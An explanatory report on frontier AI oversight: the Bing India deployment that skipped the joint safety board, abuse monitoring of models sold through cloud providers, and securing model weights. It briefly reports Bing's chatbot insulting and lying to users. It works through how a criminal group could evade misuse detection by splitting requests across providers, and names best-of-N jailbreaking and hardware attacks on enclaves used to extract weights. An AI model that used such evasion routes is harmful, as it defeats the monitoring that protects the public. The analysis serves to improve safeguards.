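Microsoft began testing a Bing chat feature in India in late 2020, using models older than GPT-4, according to a statement it gave Semafor in February 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. On November 23, 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT, a user in India posted a complaint about the Bing chatbot, which was code-named Sydney. In February 2023, Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited number of users, and Sydney became notorious when it told the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) described the Indian user's complaint afterward.

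In its February statement, Microsoft described the models it had tested in India only as "earlier models." In March, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the public Bing preview had been running on an early version of the model for five weeks, as GeekWire reported. The confirmation did not cover the tests in India.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who also estimated how many of its staff worked on AGI risks, made the allegation about India. In a June 2024 New York Times report, carried by the NZ Herald, he said some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 there in 2022. He said he had been told that Microsoft did so without the safety board's approval. According to him, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

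Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this. He said that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that the first release based on GPT-4 came in early 2023, after a joint review. Later that month he reversed himself, telling the Times that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

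Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, but Microsoft's reversal settles the main point, because a company has little reason to make such an admission falsely. The evidence is weaker for his claim that the board could have stopped the wider launch and chose not to. The retroactive approval is consistent with that claim, but also with the board having examined the tests and found nothing serious.

The first denial may have been an honest mistake. If Bing mixed answers from several models and only a small group of users saw GPT-4's, colleagues could easily have given a spokesperson the wrong information. That would also be worrying, because a company can't tell whether it needed approval if it doesn't know which model its users are talking to.

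### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the joint safety board, did not learn of the test from Sam Altman, the chief executive. According to Windows Central's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, an employee told an independent director about it after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

The directors also had reason to doubt what they were told about approvals. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of journalist Keach Hagey's reporting. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that the joint board had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India deployment among the red flags that led the directors to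 briefly fire Altman in November 2023.

A similar dispute came up in court in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had not been truthful with her about whether a new model needed the joint board's review (Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). In Hagey's account, the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Altman told Murati that the legal department thought a review was unnecessary, but OpenAI's top lawyer did not know where he got that idea. The jury sided with Altman (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026), but Musk's case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the review.

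In these cases, the problems arose before the joint board had weighed any evidence. Microsoft didn't submit the India test, and OpenAI's executives disagreed over whether they had to submit a model.

### How a check falls between two companies

Nobody has published the messages that preceded the India test, so any explanation of why Microsoft skipped the board is an inference. It could have happened without bad faith. A Bing engineer who receives a model from OpenAI could reasonably assume that OpenAI has cleared it for use. OpenAI's safety staff could also reasonably assume that Microsoft, which runs the product and knows the launch date, will come to the board before showing the model to the public. If both make these assumptions, nobody checks that the release has been approved.

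The word "test" adds to the confusion because search companies constantly try out changes on a small share of users, and an engineer may consider this part of development. But for the people in India who typed questions into Bing, the model had been deployed. A rule that applies "before release" needs to specify whether showing a model to one percent of users in one country counts as a release. A better trigger would be the first time anyone outside the two companies can use the model, because that leaves much less to interpret.

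The unauthorized test produced useful information that the companies seem to have used poorly. Users were complaining about Sydney in November, more than two months before the public preview. Microsoft says that it and OpenAI red-teamed the model extensively and that other testers looked for problems in ordinary use. Yet within days of the launch, users found that the chatbot would insult them, sulk and lie. The test had apparently revealed a problem that the official reviewers either missed or thought tolerable.

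OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against moving too fast. According to TechYes, which cites another Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's team told Microsoft that reducing GPT-4's inaccurate and strange answers in Bing might take time. Microsoft went ahead, then quickly limited the length of conversations and spent months on repairs. The large corporation was in more of a hurry than the young lab, the reverse of how people usually picture them.

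### The 2025 and 2026 agreements

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership, as OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in which Microsoft held about 27 percent. Most of the terms concern money and ownership.

Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products, including model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them, until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030 or until a panel of independent experts confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. The panel settles a commercial question and has no announced role in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

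Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before the panel confirms AGI, limits on computing power apply to the models it trains. Microsoft reviews its own models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, under its own framework.

Only one of the announced terms mentions safety. It extends Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not define the guardrails or say who would judge whether they are appropriate.

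In April 2026 the companies revised the deal again. Microsoft kept its license until 2032 but lost exclusivity, and OpenAI became free to sell its products through any cloud provider, as it now does through Amazon. The companies did not mention the Deployment Safety Board in either announcement. Outsiders can't tell whether the board still meets or lapsed as OpenAI built up its own review bodies.

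OpenAI's own bodies have gained power since the India test. The board gained the right to overrule executives on a release in December 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). Members of its Safety and Security Committee reportedly reviewed the o1 model before its release in 2024. Heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* questions how independent the committee can be when all its members sit on the company's board. As part of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI made the committee's power to halt a release a commitment to Delaware's attorney general.

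OpenAI's committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but the announced terms don't make clear whether it can stop Microsoft from using a copy Microsoft has already licensed. If it can't, the situation of 2022 could recur with a much more capable model, and an active joint board would matter more than it did then. The companies could clarify this by publishing a page or two on who has to approve what, without revealing anything about their technology.

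### Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic

Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sell access to Claude, but neither is known to review Anthropic's releases. Amazon told British competition regulators in 2024 that it had no seat on Anthropic's board and no decision-making power there. The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing court filings, that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or right to send a board observer. Both companies have invested more since, and the newer terms may differ.

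Microsoft held a nonvoting observer's seat on OpenAI's board of directors from November 2023 until July 2024, when it gave the seat up under scrutiny from competition regulators. The observer arrived a year after the India test and could not vote on releases, so the joint safety board remained Microsoft's only known means of approving them.

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined all three partnerships and concluded in January 2025 that such deals can give the cloud companies that invest in a lab sensitive technical and business information, along with some rights to be consulted. The staff did not establish that Amazon or Google receives the results of Anthropic's safety tests before the public does. Anthropic could share these results voluntarily, and a cloud provider has good reason to ask for them before it offers a model to its customers, though asking gives it much less power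 than a right to refuse a release would.

Anthropic therefore decides alone whether to release a model, with its own directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust above its executives. Its investors don't provide free reviewers, but that also means nobody at Anthropic can assume that Amazon has checked the model.

### Is a second reviewer worth having?

A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20 percent of serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4 percent. But Microsoft and OpenAI prepared a single file for their board, and a problem that the tests never revealed would be invisible to everyone who read it. Say that 10 percent of problems are missing from the file, and that each reviewer overlooks a ninth of those that are in it. Each still misses 20 percent in total, but together they now miss

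$$0.10 + 0.90 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.11$$

or about 11 percent. That is still almost half the rate of a single reviewer. Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared file, so a partner that runs a few tests of its own adds more than one that sends extra people to the meeting.

Diluted responsibility can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If each reviewer relaxes because the other is there, and so misses 45 percent of problems, the two together miss about 20 percent even when their mistakes are independent. The companies would be paying two sets of staff to do no better than one careful reviewer. The arrangement did worse than that in India, because neither company brought the model to the board before people were using it.

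Duplicated work is a smaller concern, because Microsoft has to review its products anyway and can review the model at the same time as OpenAI. The overlap does complicate headcounts. Microsoft employees who prepare a file on GPT-4 are doing safety work on OpenAI's model but count as Microsoft's responsible AI staff, so a count of OpenAI's employees would miss them.

Commercial pressure is harder to fix. Microsoft profits when OpenAI's models sell, and in 2023 it wanted a chatbot in Bing quickly. A joint board is a poor safeguard against launching too early if all its members work for companies that gain from a launch. Microsoft is also free to build rival models, which gives it a reason to delay OpenAI's releases or learn its plans. Google would face the same temptation if it could hold up Claude while trying to sell Gemini. Outside assessors have less to gain either way, though they depend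 on the lab for access.

A partner's review is still worth keeping for severe risks if each company must approve the specific version of a model in writing before anyone outside the two companies can use it. Either company should be able to refuse, and silence should count as a refusal. Under that rule, Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's written approval to put GPT-4 into Bing in India and could not have assumed that OpenAI had cleared it.

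## Models sold through cloud providers: who watches for misuse

When a lab sells a model directly, its own safeguards staff watch how customers use it. But many businesses buy from a cloud provider instead. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock sell models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google Cloud sells Claude. The cloud provider then holds the customer's contract and payment details, and is sometimes the only company that can read what the customer typed.

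### What happens to a request

An OpenAI model on Azure is the simplest case because Microsoft handles every step. The customer logs in with an Azure account, and the request goes to a copy of the model on Microsoft's computers. Filters score the prompt and the answer for harmful content and block text above a set severity. A separate monitoring system checks for signs of repeated abuse. If it finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, first by AI models and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees, who need a manager's approval to open the text. If the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Microsoft can slow down or suspend the account.

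Microsoft promises customers that their prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI, so OpenAI has no part in this review. If the Russian group behind the fake Latin American think tank had used an OpenAI model on Azure instead of ChatGPT, only Microsoft could have read the personnel reports that helped expose the operation, and only if its monitoring had flagged them.

Customers with a Microsoft account team can apply to switch off the storage and human review, though Microsoft may set stricter criteria for some advanced models. Even then, automated checks can still run on each request as it arrives.

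On Azure, by contrast, Microsoft handles login and billing, but Anthropic operates Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Some Claude models can run on Azure's computers, but the most capable ones, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Wherever the model runs, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag goes to Anthropic for review. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Anthropic's models through Microsoft because of how the arrangement handles data.

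AWS runs the models on Bedrock in accounts that the models' developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic says that its real-time classifiers apply to Fable on every platform, so AWS presumably runs those classifiers on Bedrock. For Fable, AWS stores all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its employees may read the ones that classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, it stores only flagged traffic, and software does the checking. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the customer questions, and it can suspend customers who break the rules or don't reply. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out these terms.

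Google Cloud has similar rules for Fable and Mythos. It keeps logs of everything for up to 30 days, searches them with automated tools, and lets authorized employees examine flagged prompts and suspend customers. Anthropic's access to this data is less clear. Google's documentation says customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must allow Google to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's staff or software examine the data there. Google's statement may also be out of date, because it names only the models of June 2026 and AWS has since dropped a similar arrangement.

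| Model and route | Login | Runs the model | Text kept for abuse checks | Who may read flagged text | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Samples of suspicious text | Microsoft staff | Microsoft |
| OpenAI closed models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Flagged text, up to 30 days | Software only | AWS |
| Fable on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | All text, up to 30 days | AWS staff | AWS |
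| Fable on Google Cloud | Google | Google | All text, up to 30 days | Google staff, possibly Anthropic's | Google |
| Fable on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic | All text, normally 30 days | Anthropic staff | Probably both |

The table shows the standard terms, but some customers have exemptions. The last entry is an inference. Anthropic can presumably refuse to serve a customer, while only Microsoft can close the customer's Azure account.

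Who watches for misuse depends on the service and the model as well as the cloud provider. Amazon's customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself. On Bedrock, AWS keeps no prompts for an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever settings the customer chooses, so if the filters miss misuse of that model, there is no record to examine later.

Suspected child sexual abuse images are an exception to deletion. AWS may store them, review them and report them to NCMEC. OpenAI also keeps such images for review, even when it deletes the customer's other data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

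### Delete the prompts or keep them

Many business customers want **zero data retention**, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed a request, so they can't leak later. Banks, law firms and drug companies also have rules about who may see their documents, and they have to audit every extra company that stores a copy and name it in their contracts.

Safeguards staff want a record because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many tasks that look harmless individually.

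Detecting these two examples requires different records. A company could catch someone who sends 200 versions of a forbidden request by counting each account's blocked requests, and it could delete the text. Azure's rules suggest that this is possible, because Microsoft says it can still act on recurring abuse by customers whose prompts it no longer stores. But a count would miss a project made of harmless-looking pieces, because no filter blocks any of them. A person or a program would need the text, or at least a detailed summary, to see how the pieces fit together.

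Anthropic announced that from June 9, 2026, it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days for "covered models", the ones whose abilities it considers unusually dangerous if misused. The rule began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, now also applies to versions 5.1 and 5.2, and includes use through cloud platforms. By default no Anthropic employee can read the text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that its safety systems flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Anthropic can keep text for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as breaking the usage policy.

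The new rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated, as the research firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Microsoft, which sells Claude, restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. Security analysts at Securosis criticized Amazon's rollout of the change on Bedrock, writing that customers' security teams had no warning and that Amazon's documentation didn't explain how customers would learn of a new retention rule for a model they were already using.

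In August, OpenAI sided with customers and said it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. It was also testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions. Its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Under the new system, OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. When it announced the system, outsiders could not check whether it could find patterns of misuse in interactions that nobody at OpenAI could read.

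Anthropic dropped its data retention rule about two weeks later, less than three months after it took effect. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the reversal to pushback from business customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also discussed Fable's retention problem in its application to sell shares. He lists the problem among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI. Revenue still grew by 45 percent that quarter, so the rule can't have driven away most customers, and its separate effect is unknown. The speed of the reversal suggests that one lab can't easily keep such a rule while its main rival promises to delete data.

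The replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. The customer can store the text in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of that text for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or signs of stolen passwords. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything.

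This works well against a rogue employee or a thief using a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to catch both and knows its own staff. It works poorly if the customer is the wrongdoer, because the customer would receive the warning. Anthropic limits this danger by deciding which customers are eligible. But it also lets the makers of certain products built on Claude extend zero retention to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic, so two contracts may separate Anthropic from the person using the model.

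In *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. AWS says customer-controlled storage is still planned for Bedrock, and it gives eligible customers zero retention for Fable until December 31, 2026. During that period, real-time classifiers check these customers' requests, but neither AWS nor Anthropic has a stored history to search.

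### A project spread over three services

Suppose a criminal group wants to build a tool for breaking into company networks. It buys access to Fable directly from Anthropic, through Bedrock and through Google Cloud, using a different company name each time. It divides the work so that most requests look like ordinary programming and only a few look odd.

| Company | What it can see | What it can't see |
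|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The direct account, its payments and its text | The Bedrock account, and perhaps the text on Google Cloud |
| AWS | The Bedrock account, its payments and its text, plus any servers the group rents from Amazon | Both other accounts |
| Google | The Google Cloud account, its payments and its text, plus any servers the group rents from Google | Both other accounts |

No company can tell from its own records that the three accounts belong to the same group or how the pieces of the project fit together.

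If each company investigated an account after ten mildly suspicious requests in 30 days, the group could make 24 such requests in a month, eight on each of three services, without being investigated. A company that saw all 24 and connected them would start investigating at the tenth. The group could also avoid investigation on a single service by spreading the 24 requests evenly over three months, because the company would see only about eight in any 30-day window. Anthropic's longer storage of flagged text helps only if a classifier flagged at least some of the requests as violations when they arrived.

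If the group uses Azure instead of Bedrock, Anthropic can see 16 of the 24 requests, because it operates Fable on Azure. That is enough to cross the threshold if Anthropic can connect the two accounts. A shared payment card or internet address might let it do so, but a careful group would avoid sharing either.

AWS could have passed what it saw to Anthropic under an earlier policy. In June 2026, AWS required customers of certain models to accept a setting that let it share their data with the model's developer. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* calls that setting a legacy option and says that Bedrock does not share content with developers. Instead, AWS employees do the human review that the developer requires. This is better for customers' privacy, but it gives Anthropic no way to compare what happens on Bedrock with what happens on its own service.

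The companies exchange some information about threats. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's services, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Warning a competitor about a new method of attack is much easier than handing over a customer's name and prompts, which the customer's contract may forbid. The group in the example uses no new method, so a general warning would not expose it.

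As a compromise, AWS and Google could send Anthropic classifier scores and identifiers for Fable but keep the stored text. This already happens when Claude runs on Azure's computers. If each record also included a scrambled version of the payment details, Anthropic could look for the same customer on several services without reading anyone's prompts. It would still miss careful groups and sometimes link innocent customers by mistake, so a person would have to check a match before anyone closed an account.

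### Who employs the reviewers

Selling a model through cloud providers changes which company employs some of the people who review alerts for misuse. For example, a lab's model might produce 10,000 alerts a week that need human review. At 12 minutes each, one reviewer can handle 200 in a 40-hour week, so the work requires 50 reviewers. Of these alerts, 4,000 come from direct customers, 1,000 from Azure, 3,000 from Bedrock and 2,000 from Google Cloud. The work is divided as it is for Fable, except that only one company reviews each alert.

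| | Lab | AWS | Google | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Half of the direct alerts move to Bedrock | 15 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Bedrock customers then review their own alerts | 15 | 0 | 10 | 25 |

The lab's review staff falls by 40 percent in the second row, yet reviewers still read every alert. In the third row, half of the reviewers work in the compliance departments of banks and other customers, so a count of AI safety staff would not include them. If the Bedrock customers had zero retention instead, those 25 jobs would disappear because there would be no stored text to read. This would reduce protection without changing the lab's headcount. On Google Cloud, staff could be overcounted, because if Google and Anthropic both examine the same logs, both companies may count staff for one investigation.

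Some of this work at the corporations exists only because a lab requires it. AWS reviews customers' text only for models whose developer makes human review a condition of access, and Anthropic's Fable is currently the only such family. The reviewers count as Amazon staff, although they protect against misuse of Anthropic's model. Amazon's researchers have also tested Fable and, according to media reports cited by Fortune (2026), got it to reveal information about software flaws by rewording a question, then took the finding to the White House.

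Divided review can also increase the total number of staff without improving protection. Keeping one biologist on duty around the clock to review alerts about possible biological weapons takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. If Anthropic, AWS and Google each did this for Fable, they would need 15 specialists in total, although five might handle all the alerts if they could work as one team. Each company could publish its five as evidence of its commitment to safety, but the criminal group with three accounts would still look like three unrelated customers.

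## Securing model weights on other companies' computers

Filters, monitors and account bans work only while attackers have to use a monitored service. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on other computers without these safeguards. RAND (2024), the American research organization, points out in its report on securing weights that a developer spends heavily on chips, data and research to produce them, while a thief needs only the weights, the model's design and enough computing power to run it. Running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, at the time of the report. A lab that sells its model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft has copies in many buildings it doesn't own, on machines that other companies' employees repair.

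### Who controls each layer

A thief could reach the weights through any of several layers of a rented datacenter. The lowest is the building, with its guards, locks and cameras. Inside are the hardware and its firmware, the low-level software that runs first when a machine starts. Above that, the provider normally uses a hypervisor, a program that divides each machine into virtual machines for different customers. Whoever controls the hypervisor can usually read the virtual machines' memory. The weights are encrypted on disk, but anyone who can use the key can read them. The software that loads the model could also leak them through a bug or a code library that an attacker has tampered with.

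Staff accounts are the last layer and often the easiest to attack. RAND reports that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer.

Who controls these layers depends on what the lab is buying. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, distinguishes renting machines from having the provider run the model as a service. The table's Bedrock column is partly an inference because the contracts are private.

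| Layer | Lab rents machines from a cloud | Cloud runs the lab's model, as on Bedrock | Google runs Gemini on its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | Provider | Google |
| Hardware and firmware | Provider and chipmakers | Provider and chipmakers | Google and its suppliers |
| Virtualization | Provider | Provider | Google |
| Encryption keys | Lab sets the rules; provider often runs the key service | Depends on the contract | Google |
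| Software that runs the model | Lab | Provider, on terms agreed with the lab | Google |
| Staff accounts | Each company for its own staff | Each company for its own staff | Google |

A lab can also rent "bare metal" machines, which come without the provider's hypervisor. The lab then controls the virtualization layer and is responsible for securing it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers a system can probably stop.

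| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | A cloud provider's datacenters, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted ways of using the weights, sweeps for hidden devices |
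| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, output limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

The levels are cumulative. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes a strong attacker will already have a way through some of them.

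The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, but a task force that includes security engineers from frontier labs wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the attacker as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. No lab is close to stopping such an attacker. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, though labs don't publish their security levels.

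Using a cloud provider helps most at the bottom of RAND's security scale. RAND lists cloud providers' datacenters as the physical security for security level 1 (SL1) and notes that organizations gain many protections simply by using a cloud provider. The scale adds insider threats at SL3, where renting becomes more complicated because the provider has insiders too.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights on disk, but a model can't run on encrypted weights, so at some point they have to sit readable in a machine's memory. **Confidential computing** is meant to keep the machine's own operator from reading them there. The process has several steps:

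1. The lab stores the weights encrypted, and a key service holds the key.
2. The machine sets up an enclave, a closed-off area whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never has.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The key service compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs and, if it matches, releases the key to the enclave.
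5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips.

The last step used to be a weak point because the weights could cross from the main processor to the AI chip unprotected. Nvidia's current chips encrypt that connection and the links between AI chips, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

The location of the key service matters as much as the enclave. If the lab uses the cloud's own service, a thief who takes over the lab's administrator account can rewrite the rules and get the key. Running the service on the lab's own machine elsewhere removes that risk, but the lab must build it securely and connect to it over an outside network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring the key service to run inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves it. This is also hard to build.

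Both companies also need to know what the enclave's program does. If Amazon compiles it, Anthropic can't be sure that Amazon hasn't added code that copies the weights. To solve this, each company can compile the same source code and they can check that the results are identical.

These protections work well against a curious or corrupt system administrator. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against an administrator who reads memory or copies files from a disk, but not against flawed software inside the enclave, a corrupt key administrator or a physical attack. The operator can also switch the machine off.

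Physical attacks became a practical problem in 2025. In the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks, researchers put a small device between a server's memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. An attacker who watches long enough can therefore build a dictionary that matches the encrypted data to the original. The TEE.fail researchers also extracted the keys that sign attestations, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running work outside the protected area.

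AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no fix. Intel (2025) also treats them as out of scope.

*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded cloud datacenters resist such attacks better, since the attacker needs physical access to the machine. This helps against outsiders, but a technician who replaces memory modules already has that access. A state could recruit that technician, or pressure the company that holds the chip's signing keys. Confidential computing greatly reduces the number of people at a provider who could steal weights, but the provider still has to guard against those who handle the machines.

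### Slow exits and second signatures

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. RAND estimated that frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, and a thief has to transfer all of that data out. Anthropic hopes eventually to lower its limit on outgoing data enough to catch a thief before the copy is complete.

Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes over an ordinary datacenter link of ten gigabits per second, but 23 days if the transfer rate is limited to one megabyte per second.

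But a model that serves customers has to send out its answers. A thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes of text, so a limit of one megabyte per second allows only about 170 such answers a second. A site that sends 10,000 a second needs 60 megabytes per second, and at that rate an attacker could extract the weights in a little over nine hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting outgoing data. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Both could be right about different systems, because a research cluster can work under a much lower limit than a busy public service. A busy service would have to set separate limits for each machine and look for traffic that doesn't resemble answers.

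A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. A corrupt provider that controls the network equipment could also lift the limit or route traffic around it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a physical limit at the boundary of a small, isolated area. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

Securing model weights does not protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on a research insight in a brief conversation or pick it up from a screen.

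**Two-person access** addresses a different weakness, that one employee or one stolen password could be enough to reach the weights. At Anthropic, a colleague has to approve each request for access to weights, so a thief needs two accomplices or two hacked accounts. The rule doesn't cover a technician who opens a server at a provider's site, because the technician never makes a request in Anthropic's system. The provider needs its own two-person rule for entering the server room, and the lab has to trust the provider to enforce it.

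A patient state might get around both versions by bribing, blackmailing or planting employees. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting but doubt that private companies can investigate people well enough without government help.

### Is a cloud provider's executive an insider?

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which applies to its most capable models, covers weights on other companies' machines. Anthropic must document how a model meets the standard in a partner's environment. Partners must have equivalent controls, including background protections against insiders, approval of code changes by several people, audit logs and tests by authorized hackers.

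The dispute is over which people at those partners the standard is meant to stop. Under it, Anthropic promises protection from "corporate espionage teams" but excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Amazon's datacenter staff don't clearly belong to either group.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised to protect Claude's weights from corporate espionage teams. The weights were in many ordinary datacenters belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A senior executive at one of those companies could order a corporate espionage team to take them, and could give the team practically unlimited access to the machines and a way to falsify the entry logs. Habryka argued that a competent team could then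 extract the weights without much difficulty.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every cloud deployment. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because the people involved would be insiders. Karnofsky later said that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead.

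Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access, but the standard was also supposed to cover thieves, who don't need authorization.

Habryka has the better reading of the text. Anthropic promised to resist a partner's staff unless they are insiders. If it does count them as insiders, it should have made that clear, because few readers would guess that a rival's executive counts as an insider at Anthropic.

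Karnofsky is more convincing about the danger. Stealing a customer's weights would be a crime, and it would give every other customer a reason to leave. Habryka himself estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. He compared such an attempt to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which executives took a risk that looks absurd afterwards.

Another commenter on Habryka's post cited Amazon's Nitro hardware and an outside review that found no gaps in its protection against Amazon's own operators. Habryka replied that login controls don't stop someone with physical access to the machine and unlimited time and tools. The 2025 attacks support his point about current confidential computing hardware in general, but they don't show that anyone has broken Nitro.

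An intelligence service that recruits one provider employee seems more likely to me... than an order from the top.

### Every extra cloud is another way in

Spreading a model over several clouds protects a lab from outages, price rises and a provider that wants to cut it off. For theft, the effect is the opposite, since a thief needs only one copy. If each of four providers had an independent 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one did would be

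$$1 - 0.98^4 \approx 0.078$$

or nearly 8 percent.

The weakest provider matters most. With three providers at 0.5 percent and one at 5 percent, the combined chance is about 6.4 percent, and dropping the weak one would cut it to 1.5 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies could estimate the real ones. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's datacenters were the weakest of the three, but said he was not at all confident.

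A lab can limit the damage from a breach by choosing which models to put on each company's computers, as Anthropic does by keeping Fable and Mythos off Azure's. Using several kinds of AI chip adds work because engineers have to build and test protections such as enclaves separately for each kind.

### Anthropic's own datacenters, and SpaceX's

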